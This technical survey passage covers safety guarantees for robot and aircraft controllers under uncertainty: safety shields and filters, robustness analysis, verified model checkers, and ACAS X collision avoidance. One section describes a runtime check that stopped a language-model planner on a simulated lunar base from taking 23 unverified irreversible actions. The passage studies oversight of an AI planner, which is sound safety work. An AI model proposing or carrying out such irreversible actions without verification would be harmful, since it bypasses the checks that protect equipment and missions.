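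The experiments used simulations with recorded pedestrian paths and 100 runs per setting. With 65 pedestrians in one scene, the robot kept its distance 87.2 per cent of the time without a shield, 94.3 per cent with a shield that treated the predictions as exact, and 96.7 per cent with a shield that used the circles. The shield with circles met the 95 per cent target in all nine settings. Planning took 0.35 seconds per step instead of 0.28. In the most crowded scene, the robot took 74.3 seconds to reach its destination, up from 39.6.

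This guarantee is much weaker than that of a fixed region. It covers only the average share of time the robot keeps a safe distance, so the robot may come too close in one step out of twenty. It also extends only three steps ahead, and each computation assumes that the robot is still in a winning position. If a pedestrian turns unexpectedly, the next region may contain no allowed action, so replanning can still fail. Sheng and colleagues also assume that the robot sees every pedestrian's exact position and that its particles represent its own position almost perfectly. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) addresses perception errors, but its guarantees are also probabilistic and cover a limited number of steps.

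### A fast safety filter and a slower planner

In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) use separate controllers for safety, which often requires quick reactions, and planning, which benefits from looking far ahead. The first controller steers towards the goal as if the robot were at the average position of its particles, which are samples of where it might be. The second, trained in advance by reinforcement learning, changes the command when the robot needs to find out where it is. The third, a safety filter, corrects the command if it is too risky. On their test robot, the information-gathering controller ran 10 times per second and the filter 50 times per second, with 8,000 particles.

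The filter ranks the particles by how close each has come to the unsafe area since the last measurement. It ignores the few that came closest and makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the rest safe. With 8,000 particles and an accepted risk of 1 per cent, it ignores 79.

That risk applies to each interval between measurements. A ten-second run with five measurements per second has 50 intervals, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe throughout is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. Guaranteeing a 99 per cent probability of safety over the whole run requires limiting the risk to about 0.02 per cent per interval and using at least 5,000 particles. The formula that Vahs and colleagues give for this adjustment is wrong, and would allow a risk of 8.8 per cent per interval.

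The guarantee requires that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, that the filter always finds a suitable command, and that a new measurement never turns an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one. The method does not compute a region in advance to ensure that a suitable command always exists, so the filter can fail to find one.

In one simulated task, a robot on a line has to find its position before going to the goal, but its sensor works best beside the unsafe area. The table shows the results of 100 runs. CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW are tree-search planners that limit expected cost.

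| Controller | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW, 1 s time steps | 72% | 69% | 40% |
| CPOMCPOW, 0.1 s time steps | 52% | 86% | 47% |
| CPFT-DPW, 1 s time steps | 90% | 35% | 35% |
| CPFT-DPW, 0.1 s time steps | 66% | 79% | 56% |
| Layered design without safety filter | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| Layered design without information gathering | 51% | 100% | 51% |
| Full layered design | 99% | 100% | 99% |

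Shorter time steps made the tree-search planners safer but less likely to reach the goal, which supports using separate controllers. In a second task, the full design succeeded in 95 per cent of runs and the tree-search planners in none. But those planners optimise a different objective, and Vahs and colleagues used settings from earlier work, so better tuning might reduce the difference.

The design can also be too cautious. In a third task, the robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls. Vahs and colleagues had to accept a risk of 10 per cent per interval because the robot wouldn't have moved under a stricter limit. In one run, the filter and the other controllers counteracted each other, and the robot stood still until time ran out. Switching to pure information gathering after one second without progress solved this case, but it hasn't been proven to work every time.

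### A language model as the planner

In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply a safety check to a planner that nobody can verify, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In simulation, the model directs a robot that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an uncrewed lunar base. For the check, engineers decide in advance which actions the robot can't undo and what must be true before each one, rather than precomputing a region.

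The robot may carry out a reversible action unless it knows that one of the action's conditions is false. Before an irreversible action, it must verify every condition by measurement, and a record or a statement by the language model doesn't count. Two actions are irreversible. Removing a module from a unit that is switched on damages the connector, and handing over cargo locks it in place. The removal also needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes.

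Huang and colleagues prove that no irreversible action happens under false conditions, whatever the planner proposes. The proof assumes that conclusive measurements are correct and that actions change only what the model lists. They compared their rule with two others on nine missions, with three runs each:

| Rule | Successful runs | Median mission time |
|---|---|---|
| Verify conditions only before irreversible actions | 25 of 27 | 991 s |
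| Verify conditions before every action | 25 of 27 | 1,098 s |
| Act unless a condition is known to be false | 24 of 27 | 801 s |

Across all 58 runs with the new rule, the language model or the experimenters proposed 23 irreversible actions with unverified conditions, and the check stopped every one. In 36 runs with the most permissive rule, the check allowed all 21 such proposals, eight of which were hazardous. In 21,000 simpler simulated trials with correct measurements, the new rule allowed no hazardous actions, while the permissive rule allowed one in about 7 per cent of trials. Verifying everything sometimes left the robot stuck. For example, it couldn't put an item down without checking that the space was free, and it couldn't check while its gripper was full.

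The study also compares online planning with procedures written in advance. The original procedures completed none of the seven missions with unexpected faults or obstacles, while the language model completed 20 of 21 runs. After engineers revised the procedures for six of these missions, one system completed four and the other completed all six. But on routine deliveries, the prewritten procedures took about 470 seconds, compared with 1,201 for online planning.

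These times exclude the language model's computing time, because Huang and colleagues stopped the mission clock during each call to the model. The median call took 16 seconds, and the median total per run was 744 seconds. A slow answer can't make the check approve an unsafe action, but it can make the robot miss a deadline, such as the last chance to communicate before Earth sets.

The proof covers only the actions that engineers have labelled irreversible. Picking up and putting down objects were labelled reversible, but the robot dropped items in 10 of 196 attempts at these actions and could not pick anything up off the ground. Five runs with the new rule failed for this reason. A winning region computed from a model that included drops would have allowed these actions only if the robot could still reach its goal after a drop.

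## Tests of guarantees when the model or the checker is wrong

A proof that a controller meets its requirement applies only to the model, and the controller can miss the requirement on a machine that behaves slightly differently. The four-node grid controller stays safe with probability 0.729 in its model, where moves succeed 90 per cent of the time. If real moves succeed 88 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.681, below the threshold of 0.7. The controller needs a success rate of about 88.8 per cent to meet that threshold, and an engineer would need roughly 2,400 trial moves to tell that rate apart from 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues estimated their robot's movement failures from 100 commands.

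Sensor errors can do more damage. In the grid model, the robot never misreads a colour. Suppose one time in a thousand it reads gray in the blue cell at the top of the grid. The controller then sends it up and off the edge. Since the robot keeps returning to that cell, this is bound to happen eventually, and the probability of staying safe forever drops from 0.729 to 0. The guarantee of a shield for an almost-sure objective would still hold after the change in the success rate, but not with the misreading, because the misreading is impossible in the model.

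Dividing continuous space into cells causes a subtler error. A robot that travels 0.6 metres per step needs one or two steps to cross a one-metre cell, depending on where it entered. A model that records only which cell the robot is in might give it a 60 per cent chance of leaving at each step. The modelled robot then crosses ten cells in ten steps about 0.6 per cent of the time, although the real robot can never do so. A controller that counts steps to work out its position may therefore pass the check and still turn in the wrong place.

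### A sensor that gets worse

Suppose a vehicle comes to a road that is blocked 10 per cent of the time. Its sensor is right 95 per cent of the time. The controller takes two readings and goes ahead only if both are "clear". Otherwise it takes a detour, which is always safe. The vehicle crashes if the road is blocked and both readings are wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025. The controller therefore meets a safety threshold of 0.999 comfortably, as long as the model is right:

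| Real conditions | Crash probability | Above 0.999? |
|---|---|---|
| as in the model | 0.00025 | yes |
| sensor right 92% of the time | 0.00064 | yes |
| sensor right 85% of the time | 0.00225 | no |
| road blocked half the time | 0.00125 | no |
| both readings wrong together | 0.005 | no |

In the last row, the model is missing a state. Low sun might blind the sensor for a minute, so that whenever the first reading is wrong, the second is too. The sensor is still right 95 per cent of the time, but the model has no state for "blinded" and treats the two errors as independent.

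This controller tolerates any sensor error rate below 10 per cent. With three readings instead of two, it would tolerate rates below about 21 per cent, but the vehicle would take an unnecessary detour on 14 per cent of clear roads instead of 10 per cent, even when the sensor works as designed.

### Computing how far a sensor can drift

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method for computing this margin for any finite-state controller. The user chooses how much expected reward the controller may lose. The method then finds the largest δ for which the loss stays within this limit even if every observation probability shifts by up to δ, in the worst combination. In the vehicle example, with a reward of −1 for a crash and a permitted loss of 0.00075, δ is 0.05.

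The search over δ is simple. A larger δ allows everything that a smaller one does, so the worst case can only get worse as δ grows. The program can therefore find δ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and 24 halvings determine it to within one ten-millionth. Finding the worst case for a given δ is difficult, and how to do it depends on the kind of deviation the engineer is considering.

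A "sticky" deviation is fixed from the start and depends only on the state and the action, like the error of a badly calibrated camera. A "non-sticky" deviation may also depend on everything that has happened so far. Kraske and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rover that must determine whether it can drive through sand. It can do so if the grains are either large and smooth or small and angular. The controller measures size first and then texture, and it stores the size reading in its current node.

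Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover would get stuck. The rover drives into it if it measures the size correctly but misreads the texture, or if it gets the size wrong but reads the texture correctly. A sticky deviation must use the same texture error rate whether or not the rover measured the size correctly, so raising the risk in one case lowers it in the other. A non-sticky deviation can use different rates and raise the risk in both. For a permitted loss of 10 per cent, the controller tolerates a δ of 0.1078 for sticky deviations and 0.1006 for non-sticky ones.

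The non-sticky result is never larger than the sticky one, so engineers can use it as a cautious estimate. It can be computed in polynomial time, even though there are infinitely many histories. A finite-state controller in a given node behaves the same way however it got there, and Kraske and colleagues prove that the worst case is no worse if the error rates depend on the whole history than if they depend only on the current node. The program can therefore pick the worst error rates separately for each pair of state and node. In the sticky case, a single unknown rate affects several nodes at once, so the program has to find the rates that are worst overall. No polynomial-time method for this exists unless P = NP, and the known bound is exponential in the number of unknown rates.

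The running times reflect this. The sticky tests covered 35 steps, while the non-sticky RockSample tests had no time limit on the task, so the comparison is approximate:

| Problem | States | Non-sticky | Sticky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, horizon 5 | 12 | 0.006 s | 277 s |
| Tiger, horizon 6 | 14 | 0.013 s | out of memory |
| RockSample(5,5) | 801 | 1.7 s | 121 s |
| RockSample(7,7) | 6,273 | 351 s | 12,487 s |
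| RockSample(8,8) | 16,385 | 1,844 s | not reported |

For the largest problem, the controller had 47 nodes and the program analysed a chain of 1.54 million states. The number of error rates that matter limits the sticky method. The Tiger problem with 14 states has ten, while each RockSample problem has two.

The margins vary widely. In the standard Tiger problem, where listening is 85 per cent accurate, a δ of 0.0031 is enough to lower the expected reward by 5 per cent. This corresponds to accuracy falling to 84.7 per cent. On RockSample(5,5), the same relative loss takes a δ of 0.14, and even the worst possible deviation reduces the reward by no more than 35 per cent. Another test compared two controllers for inspecting machine parts, one designed for an inspection machine that is 99 per cent accurate and the other for one that is 90 per cent accurate. Both let through about one faulty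 part in 100 under their own assumptions, so an ordinary model check would rate them as equal, but the controller for the less accurate machine tolerates far more additional error.

The method can miss dangerous sensor errors because it assumes that observations with probability zero in the model stay impossible. If the model includes a perfect sensor, the program has nothing to vary and returns δ = 1, the best possible score. The grid controller would get this score even though a single misread colour can send the robot off the grid. Engineers should therefore put a small error rate into the model for every sensor before they run the analysis. The method also doesn't vary the transition probabilities, so it wouldn't reveal the grid controller's sensitivity to failed moves.

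### Controllers that must work in several models

Engineers can also list the models they consider possible and look for one controller that meets the requirement in all of them, instead of measuring the margin afterwards. In November 2025, Heck and colleagues presented a tool for this. A logic solver proposes a policy, and the tool looks for a model in the set where that policy fails. If it finds one, the solver must propose a policy that also works in that model. In their example, a beetle on a small grid must choose one direction for each floor colour and reach a target from any of three corners. The first policy fails from the bottom right corner, and the next one works from all three.

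The tool solved 43 of 82 problems of this kind within 30 minutes each. An extended version of PAYNT also solved 43, but each tool solved 16 that the other didn't, so together they solved 59. The tool did best when the policy also had to fit into a small decision tree that a person can read, solving 77 of 112 such problems, compared with 24 for the only available alternative. "Solved" includes proofs that no tree of the given size works in every model.

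One of these trees shows the limits of the approach. A robot has to collect four rocks on a six-by-six grid without knowing where they are. The tool found a five-node tree that takes the robot through every cell. It works because the robot slips to the left 10 per cent of the time, which turns its path into a spiral. The tree works for every arrangement of rocks, but all the models in the set share the same slip rate, and a robot that slipped less often might never reach some of the cells.

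*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) deals with much larger sets of models. A hidden-model POMDP is a finite set of POMDPs that share the same actions and observations, and one of these POMDPs is the true model. In the paper's introductory example, an agent has to get past an obstacle that could be in any of three rows, while wind pushes the agent south. Controllers tuned to a single obstacle position hit the obstacle at least once on average in one of the other models. A two-node controller computed for all three positions hits it with a probability of at most 2 per cent.

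The algorithm starts with an arbitrary controller that chooses actions at random with adjustable probabilities. It finds the model in which this controller does worst, adjusts the probabilities in ten small steps to improve the result there, and then finds the worst model again. It merges the models, storing an action only once wherever it has the same effect in many of them, so that it doesn't have to check them one by one. This let it handle about 131,000 models. Conventional methods could use only ten of those models, and after an hour their best controller scored 36 per cent lower in the worst case than the algorithm's controller.

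Considering every model didn't always improve the result. On a problem with 1,600 larger models, the same algorithm did 23 per cent better when it trained on only ten of them, probably because each round took less time. The finished controller's worst-case score is still guaranteed for the whole set, because model checking computes it. But the search can get stuck at a local optimum.

### Improving a controller from recorded data

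Sometimes engineers have no reliable model but do have records of an existing controller. Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023), in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, use such records to compute a better controller. For each pair of memory node and observation, their program estimates from the records what each action leads to. It then optimises the choice of actions, but if an action was recorded no more than N times for that pair, the new controller must choose it as often as the old one did.

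A theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the new controller's expected reward is at most ζ lower than the old one's. The formula for ζ is too loose to be useful in practice. With three nodes, four observations, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and 100 records of each action in each situation (N = 100), the error term at 95 per cent confidence is 36 times the largest possible total reward. Reducing it to a tenth of that reward would take about 13 million records of each action in each situation. The proof also assumes that a limited number of past observations is enough to predict what happens next, which isn't true of two of the three test problems.

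The experiments are more encouraging. In a maze that nearly satisfies the assumption, the new controllers were reliably better than the old one even with N = 5, and only the worst 1 per cent of results fell below it. When data was scarce, optimising without the restriction often produced considerably worse controllers. But on a voicemail task where the old controller had no memory, the restricted method also produced worse controllers, and the solution was to give the new controller more memory, not to raise N.

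"Safe" here means "not much worse on average than the old controller". If the old controller crashes once in 10,000 runs, the new one may crash just as often. The records may also contain no crashes, in which case the program cannot learn from them to avoid one.

### Updating the model during operation

An online planner can use a corrected model at its next decision. Suppose the accuracy of the vehicle's sensor has fallen to 85 per cent. Given the new figure, the planner calculates that two clear readings still leave a 0.34 per cent chance of a blocked road. It can take a third reading, and if that is also clear, the chance falls to 0.06 per cent. The theorems about the planner's search hold for whatever model it is given, so the update doesn't invalidate them.

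Until someone corrects the assumed sensor accuracy, however, the planner makes the same mistake as the controller. It assumes an accuracy of 95 per cent, so after two clear readings it calculates a 0.03 per cent chance that the road is blocked, less than a tenth of the true value. More simulations don't help, because they all use the wrong sensor model.

Any change to the model voids the controller's proof until a model checker has run again, and if the controller fails the check, engineers have to synthesise a new one. The analysis by Kraske and colleagues can make a rerun unnecessary. If engineers already know that the controller tolerates error rates up to 10 per cent and they measure 8 per cent, the guarantee still holds.

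In either case, the drop in accuracy has to be detected. The vehicle can do this without knowing the true state of the road by tracking how often its two readings disagree, which is 9.5 per cent of the time at the original accuracy and 25.5 per cent at the lower one. But if low sun makes both readings wrong together, they agree, and this test does not detect the error.

### When the checker gets the answer wrong

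Even with a perfect model, the program that checks the controller can make mistakes. Most probabilistic model checkers approximate the solution to their equations using value iteration, which starts with a crash probability of zero for every state that isn't bad and repeatedly updates all the values. They usually stop when an update changes the values by less than some small amount, such as one millionth. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) points out that the result can then be arbitrarily far from the true value.

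For example, suppose that in each step a machine crashes with probability 0.0000005, reaches permanent safety with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. It will eventually do one or the other, so its eventual crash probability is 0.5. The first update raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0000005. Because this change is less than a millionth, the program stops and reports that the machine is almost perfectly safe.

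Interval iteration avoids this by running two calculations, one that starts from 0 and rises and one that starts from 1 and falls. The true value always lies between them, and the program stops only when they nearly meet. In the example, this takes about 14 million updates. The model also needs preparation, because certain loops could otherwise keep the two values apart forever.

Rounding is another source of error. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly larger than 0.3. If a controller can stay safe in two separate ways, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, a program could therefore report that the total probability of staying safe exceeds 0.3 when it is exactly 0.3. Kohlen and colleagues solve this by always rounding the lower bound on the probability down and the upper bound up. They proved their whole program correct, from the mathematics down to low-level code, in Isabelle/HOL,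 a proof assistant that checks every logical step. The program ran about as fast as existing unverified tools.

They went this far partly because experts have made mistakes. The published description of another sound algorithm had an omission that affects only one of 78 standard test models. A leading tool's version of interval iteration for expected rewards never finishes on some inputs.

### Answers that others can check

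Instead of proving the whole checker correct, one can have it produce evidence for each answer. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) developed such certificates in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. To certify an upper limit on the crash probability, the model checker supplies one number for each state, with 1 for bad states. A much simpler program then tests that each state's number is at least the average of the numbers after one step. If the test passes, each number is a valid upper limit for its state.

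Suppose a machine is equally likely to crash, reach permanent safety or stay where it is at each step. The correct probability of eventually crashing is 0.5, which passes the test because (1 + 0 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.5. If a faulty program outputs 0.4, the average is (1 + 0 + 0.4) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.47, which is larger than 0.4, so the test fails. An output of 0.6 passes because it is a valid upper bound on the probability. The wrong answer from value iteration in the earlier example would also fail, since the average there is about twice the output value.

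A certificate that a machine reaches its goal with *at least* some probability must also include a distance for each state, to show that the goal is within reach. Without distances, the certificate could give any probability to a state that only leads back to itself and still pass the check. Threshold safety limits the probability of entering a bad state, so it needs only the simpler certificate without distances.

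Chatterjee and colleagues extended Storm to produce certificates and got valid ones for 396 of 447 test problems. Interval iteration with ordinary rounding produced many invalid certificates, which the test rejected. Safer rounding and smaller update steps fixed many of these cases. Producing certificates typically made the calculation take up to four times as long. Producing them usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states and usually timed out above ten million. The 53-node hallway controller has 8,162 pairs, well below 100,000, but a 100-node controller for RockSample(15,15) has 737 million, far above ten million.

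The program that checks the certificates has been proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, so users don't have to trust Storm's calculations. They still have to trust the software that translates the engineer's description into states and probabilities, which nobody has verified yet. If that software drops a transition, the certificate will be valid for the wrong model.

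## Deployed systems: aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation regulators have accepted a precomputed policy for a decision problem with hidden states. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close, using a table that engineers computed in advance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains its design and how it gained acceptance. Co-author Mykel Kochenderfer helped develop ACAS X, so this is partly an insider's account.

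Regulators have approved ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, but the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, stated in early 2026 that no ACAS Xa systems were operational. Airliners still rely on the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), an older system with hand-written rules.

### The rules in TCAS

Both systems are a last layer of protection after flight planning and air traffic control, and they are most active in the final minute before a possible collision. They give two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory tells the pilots to look out for another aircraft, the intruder. A resolution advisory tells them how to change their climb or descent. TCAS chooses a resolution advisory roughly as follows:

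1. It extends both flight paths in straight lines at constant speed and checks whether the aircraft will soon come too close.
2. If so, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to react. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft.
3. It projects the available advisories in that direction and issues the mildest one that leaves enough distance, for example 400 feet.

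Many other rules deal with noisy sensors and with strengthening or reversing an advisory. In simulations that Katz, Moss and colleagues cite, TCAS makes a mid-air collision about 8 times less likely if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 times less likely if both carry it and both crews follow its advice.

The straight-line projection causes many unnecessary alerts. An aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute may be about to level off 1,000 feet below another. If it kept climbing, it would reach the other's altitude 20 seconds later, so TCAS may raise an alarm even though both crews are doing what they should. Developers have found this hard to fix because changing one rule can affect the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are difficult to predict.

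### Computing the table

For ACAS X, engineers instead specified what the system should avoid and used a program to compute the best action in each situation. The version for airliners describes an encounter with five variables: the altitude difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time τ until the aircraft are too close horizontally.

Using τ keeps the table small. If each variable had 20 possible values, five variables would give 3.2 million states, and replacing τ with the distance, bearing, relative heading and two horizontal speeds would raise that to 512 billion. But τ also omits information. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) studies an open-source system loosely modelled on ACAS X. In its model, τ falls by exactly one every second, so the model can't represent an aircraft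 that turns away.

The ACAS X model treats the intruder's accelerations and the pilot's reaction time as random, with small accelerations more likely than large ones. It assigns a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

The program starts at τ = 0, where it is clear which states are collisions, and works backwards:

Q(s, a, τ) = R(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′, τ − 1)

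Here s stands for the other four variables. In a made-up example, a collision has a reward of −1,000 and an advisory has a reward of −10. In some state shortly before the end, the probability of a collision is 0.5 without an advisory and 0.2 with a climb. The program stores −500 for "no advisory" and −210 for "climb". If climbing is the best action, it uses −210 as the value of this state when it calculates values for one second earlier. Since every encounter in this model ends when τ reaches 0, the calculation doesn't need a discount factor.

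### Looking up an action in flight

In flight, ACAS X can't determine the exact state. For example, the other aircraft's reported altitude is rounded, and its bearing is hard to measure. The tracking software therefore produces a belief, which is a set of possible states with weights. ACAS X looks up the value of each action in each of these states, interpolating between table entries, and takes the weighted average for each action. This is the QMDP approximation described in the first section.

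A small example with two possible states shows the effect. The numbers are again made up:

| Action | Value if intruder is 200 ft above | Value if intruder is 200 ft below | Average, 70% above | Average, 90% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| climb | −310 | −20 | −223 | −281 |
| descend | −20 | −310 | −107 | −49 |
| no advisory | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |

The best choice is to wait when the intruder is 70 per cent likely to be above, and to descend when it is 90 per cent likely to be. A system that used only the most likely altitude would advise a descent in both cases. TCAS uses a single estimate, although one of its rules blocks resolution advisories when the intruder's track is very uncertain.

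QMDP may overrate waiting, as it did in the earlier road example, but this is probably less of a problem for ACAS X than for a rover that has to go and inspect a rock. ACAS X receives new measurements of the other aircraft about every second whatever the pilot does, so it has little need for actions that gather information.

Before choosing an action, ACAS X also adds penalties that aren't in the table, such as one for descending near the ground. At 90 per cent, a penalty of 500 lowers the value of descending from −49 to −549, and "no advisory" becomes the best choice. Penalties also keep two equipped aircraft from making the same move. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other then adds a large penalty to every climb.

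The table covers only pairs of aircraft. With several intruders, ACAS X looks up each action's value for each intruder separately, keeps the lowest value for each action, and chooses the action whose lowest value is highest. If one intruder is above and another below, climbing scores badly because of the first and descending because of the second, so ACAS X may issue no advisory even if a three-aircraft calculation would find a better action.

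ACAS X is therefore a hybrid. Engineers compute the table in advance, but the system does the tracking and weighting and adds the extra costs in flight. The lookup takes very little computation, so decision latency isn't an obstacle. However, checking every number in the table isn't enough to predict what the system will advise, because the advice also depends on the belief and the extra costs.

### Where neither climbing nor descending helps

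Katz, Moss and colleagues show a simplified policy with three actions: climb, descend and no advisory. In a region just before a collision, the policy gives no advisory because neither climbing nor descending can still prevent it.

The aircraft's limits explain why such a region exists. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) give the expected response to an ACAS X instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute as a five-second delay followed by an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. After the delay, an aircraft in level flight needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, the vertical distance that counts as a near collision. If the intruder is at the same altitude and flying level, an instruction to climb or descend at that rate has to come at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft meet.

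With the made-up rewards above, a climb or descent that can't prevent the collision has a value of −1,010, while doing nothing has a value of −1,000. Doing nothing scores higher because an advisory carries a small penalty. With these numbers, an advisory is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a collision by more than one percentage point. The table maximises expected reward and doesn't guarantee any safety threshold.

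The table also has a second region without an advisory, further from the collision, where it is too early for one rather than too late. If both aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, it isn't yet clear whether the intruder will end up above or below. Waiting a few seconds makes it easier to choose the right direction, and there is still time to act.

Engineers can find both regions before any aircraft carries the system. They can then change the penalties so that alerts come earlier, or estimate how often aircraft are likely to enter the region where it is too late. With an online planner, they might discover the same problem only in flight. But neither precomputing nor any other method of choosing between a climb and a descent can help an aircraft that is already in that region, for instance because the intruder turned towards it at the last moment.

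### Simulations and flight tests

Developers tested ACAS X mainly in simulation, using statistical models of how aircraft behave near each other, called encounter models. Researchers built the models from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. One part of a model samples the starting positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and another samples the changes from one moment to the next.

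The usual safety measure is the number of near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. By one estimate, fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. If the probability of a near mid-air collision is one in a billion, estimating it by ordinary simulation takes billions of encounters, so developers use importance sampling.

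They also use adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement-learning program searches for the most likely ways to make the system fail. It can find weaknesses that people wouldn't think to test for, but a search that finds no failure doesn't prove there are none.

Tuning ACAS X took 15 months. Developers simulated encounters, adjusted the logic by hand or with an optimisation program, and simulated again. Two rounds of flight tests with 279 scripted encounters then served to check the simulations, collect pilots' opinions and reveal performance problems. In a separate nine-month evaluation, ACAS Xa flew across the United States in unscripted conditions. That evaluation led to changes in the traffic advisories and the tracking software, which are both outside the table of resolution advisories.

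Flight tests on this scale can't measure the collision risk. Even if all 279 encounters had gone perfectly, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Katz, Moss and colleagues put the current rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners at about one in 650 million flight hours. To show from flight experience alone that a new system does at least as well, it would have to fly almost two billion hours without a collision, or about 26 years of worldwide jet traffic. The case for ACAS X therefore depends on the encounter models being accurate.

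In simulations based on real encounters, ACAS Xa improved safety by 20 per cent and reduced alerts by 65 per cent compared with TCAS, according to US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studies cited by the NTSB. Fewer alerts may also improve safety indirectly. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that pilots are more likely to follow a resolution advisory if they get fewer unnecessary ones.

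### How regulators approved it

Approval of ACAS X began with a technical standard. Committees of regulators, manufacturers, pilots, controllers and airlines agreed on the required performance, and other groups evaluated the system independently. The published standard includes the decision logic as program code. Manufacturers of TCAS had to turn a complicated set of rules into software, whereas for ACAS X they mostly have to implement table lookups. Aircraft can receive an improved policy as a new table.

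The FAA then issued an order on how to build equipment that meets the standard. Each manufacturer must still show that its equipment works on a particular type of aircraft, and pilots and air traffic controllers need training. A new table can change the system's behaviour in any situation, so developers have to repeat the simulations after each update.

None of these steps requires a proof that the probability of a collision stays below some limit. ACAS X is a precomputed policy that regulators accepted after extensive testing, but it isn't a verified controller in the sense used for the synthesis tools.

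### What the formal proofs cover

Researchers have proved theorems about ACAS X advisories, but not about the whole system. Cleaveland and colleagues explain that the main table has about 29 million interpolation regions, which lead to at least half a trillion cases. At one second per case, checking them all would take about 16,000 years of processor time.

Formal analysis of ACAS X has proved results about safe regions. An advisory's safe region is a set of relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near collision. This guarantee holds if ACAS X issues an advisory inside that advisory's safe region, but the proof doesn't show that ACAS X always does so.

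Earlier proofs apply only to intruders that fly straight at constant speed, which leaves out some of the most dangerous encounters. For example, two aircraft might approach each other at the same altitude and both start the same climb. The vertical distance between them then stays at zero, although each climb would have been safe if the other aircraft had kept flying straight.

Cleaveland and colleagues therefore model the encounter as a game in which the intruder can make its own decisions, including the worst possible ones. They use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that an aircraft starting in a safe region always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision. Different versions of the model let the intruder change its vertical speed or, to a limited extent, its horizontal direction.

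The proofs still assume that the intruder's vertical acceleration is limited and that the pilot's own aircraft can outmanoeuvre it. If the intruder is more agile and tries to collide, no strategy can guarantee safety. The pilot must also respond to advisories as the model assumes. A proof with that assumption wouldn't have applied to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, which happened after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted its TCAS advisory.

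### Replacing the table with neural networks

The ACAS X table takes up a lot of memory, so researchers have trained neural networks to imitate it. Katz, Julian and colleagues report that the networks reduce storage by a factor of 1,000 and perform similarly in simulation. Their open-source system uses a separate network, with about 3,000 parameters, for each previous advisory.

But engineers can't check a network entry by entry, as they can a table. The network might match the table at every point they test and give a different advisory in between. Other researchers had already proved simple properties of networks for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. One is that the system always issues an alert when an intruder is directly ahead. Such a property concerns a single decision, so it doesn't show whether a sequence of decisions avoids a collision.

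Katz, Julian and colleagues therefore developed a method that bounds the probability of a near collision over a whole encounter:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells.
2. Use a verification tool to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in each cell.
3. Work backwards from τ = 0, assuming the worst of these advisories in each cell and the worst next cell for each random outcome.
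4. Split the cells where these assumptions make the largest difference, and repeat.

Splitting cells in the last step is essential. In a simplified test with a fixed vertical speed for the intruder, it lowered the upper bound on the probability of a near collision from 1 to 0.0268. For the full system, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. It proved that the probability of a near collision is below 0.0605 from every starting state 40 seconds before the aircraft come too close horizontally.

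That number is an upper bound on the risk from the worst starting state, in which both aircraft are descending very fast, rather than an accident rate. The method is designed to overestimate the risk, and the model also makes the pessimistic assumption that pilots accelerate in the wrong direction 20 per cent of the time. However, the model assumes that the exact state is available to the system, so the bound leaves out sensor errors and the belief-weighted lookup. Using the method, the researchers also found a mistake in how they had generated the networks, which they might otherwise have missed.

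### The collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025, an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The airliner's TCAS gave a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory (an instruction to climb or descend). The airliner was less than 500 feet above the ground, and TCAS blocks all resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent. The helicopter had no collision avoidance system, and the rules didn't require one.

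The 900-foot limit was meant to prevent unnecessary alerts. According to the NTSB, aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which can prevent many of these false alarms, but nobody lowered the limit.

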